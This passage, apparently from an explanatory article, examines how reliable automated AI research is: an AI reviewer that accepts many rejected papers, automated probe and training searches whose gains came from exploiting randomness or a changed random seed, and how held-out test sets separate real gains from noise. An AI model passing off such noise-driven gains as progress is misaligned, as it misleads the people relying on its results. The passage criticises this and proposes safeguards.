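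However, these scores come from an updated automated reviewer. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its underlying model's training data, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as for people. But it accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected, so its scores for borderline papers aren't very reliable. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) compares both versions of the AI Scientist with other research systems, using several models as reviewers. This should reduce the effect of mistakes that differ between models, but not of biases they share.

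Researchers have also automated parts of interpretability research. Some used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving code by trial and selection, to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. They found that a large early gain came from exploiting randomness, so they took their main results from data the search had not used. In another automated project, run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the last "improvement" was a change to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run.

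This happens because automated systems can try so many options. Suppose a system tests 100 combinations of layer and strength for a steering vector, and none has any real effect. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the 100 will look about 2.5 points better than no steering, but its expected gain on new prompts is zero.

One researcher who had an AI model search for better interpretability tools accepted that many of its gains were probably noise, but thought the search was worthwhile even if 90% were, as long as the rest contained a real insight. That is reasonable if there is an easy way to tell which 10% to keep. For steering vectors, researchers can do this by using one set of prompts to build the vector, a second to choose the layer and strength, and a third, withheld from the system, to test the final choice once.
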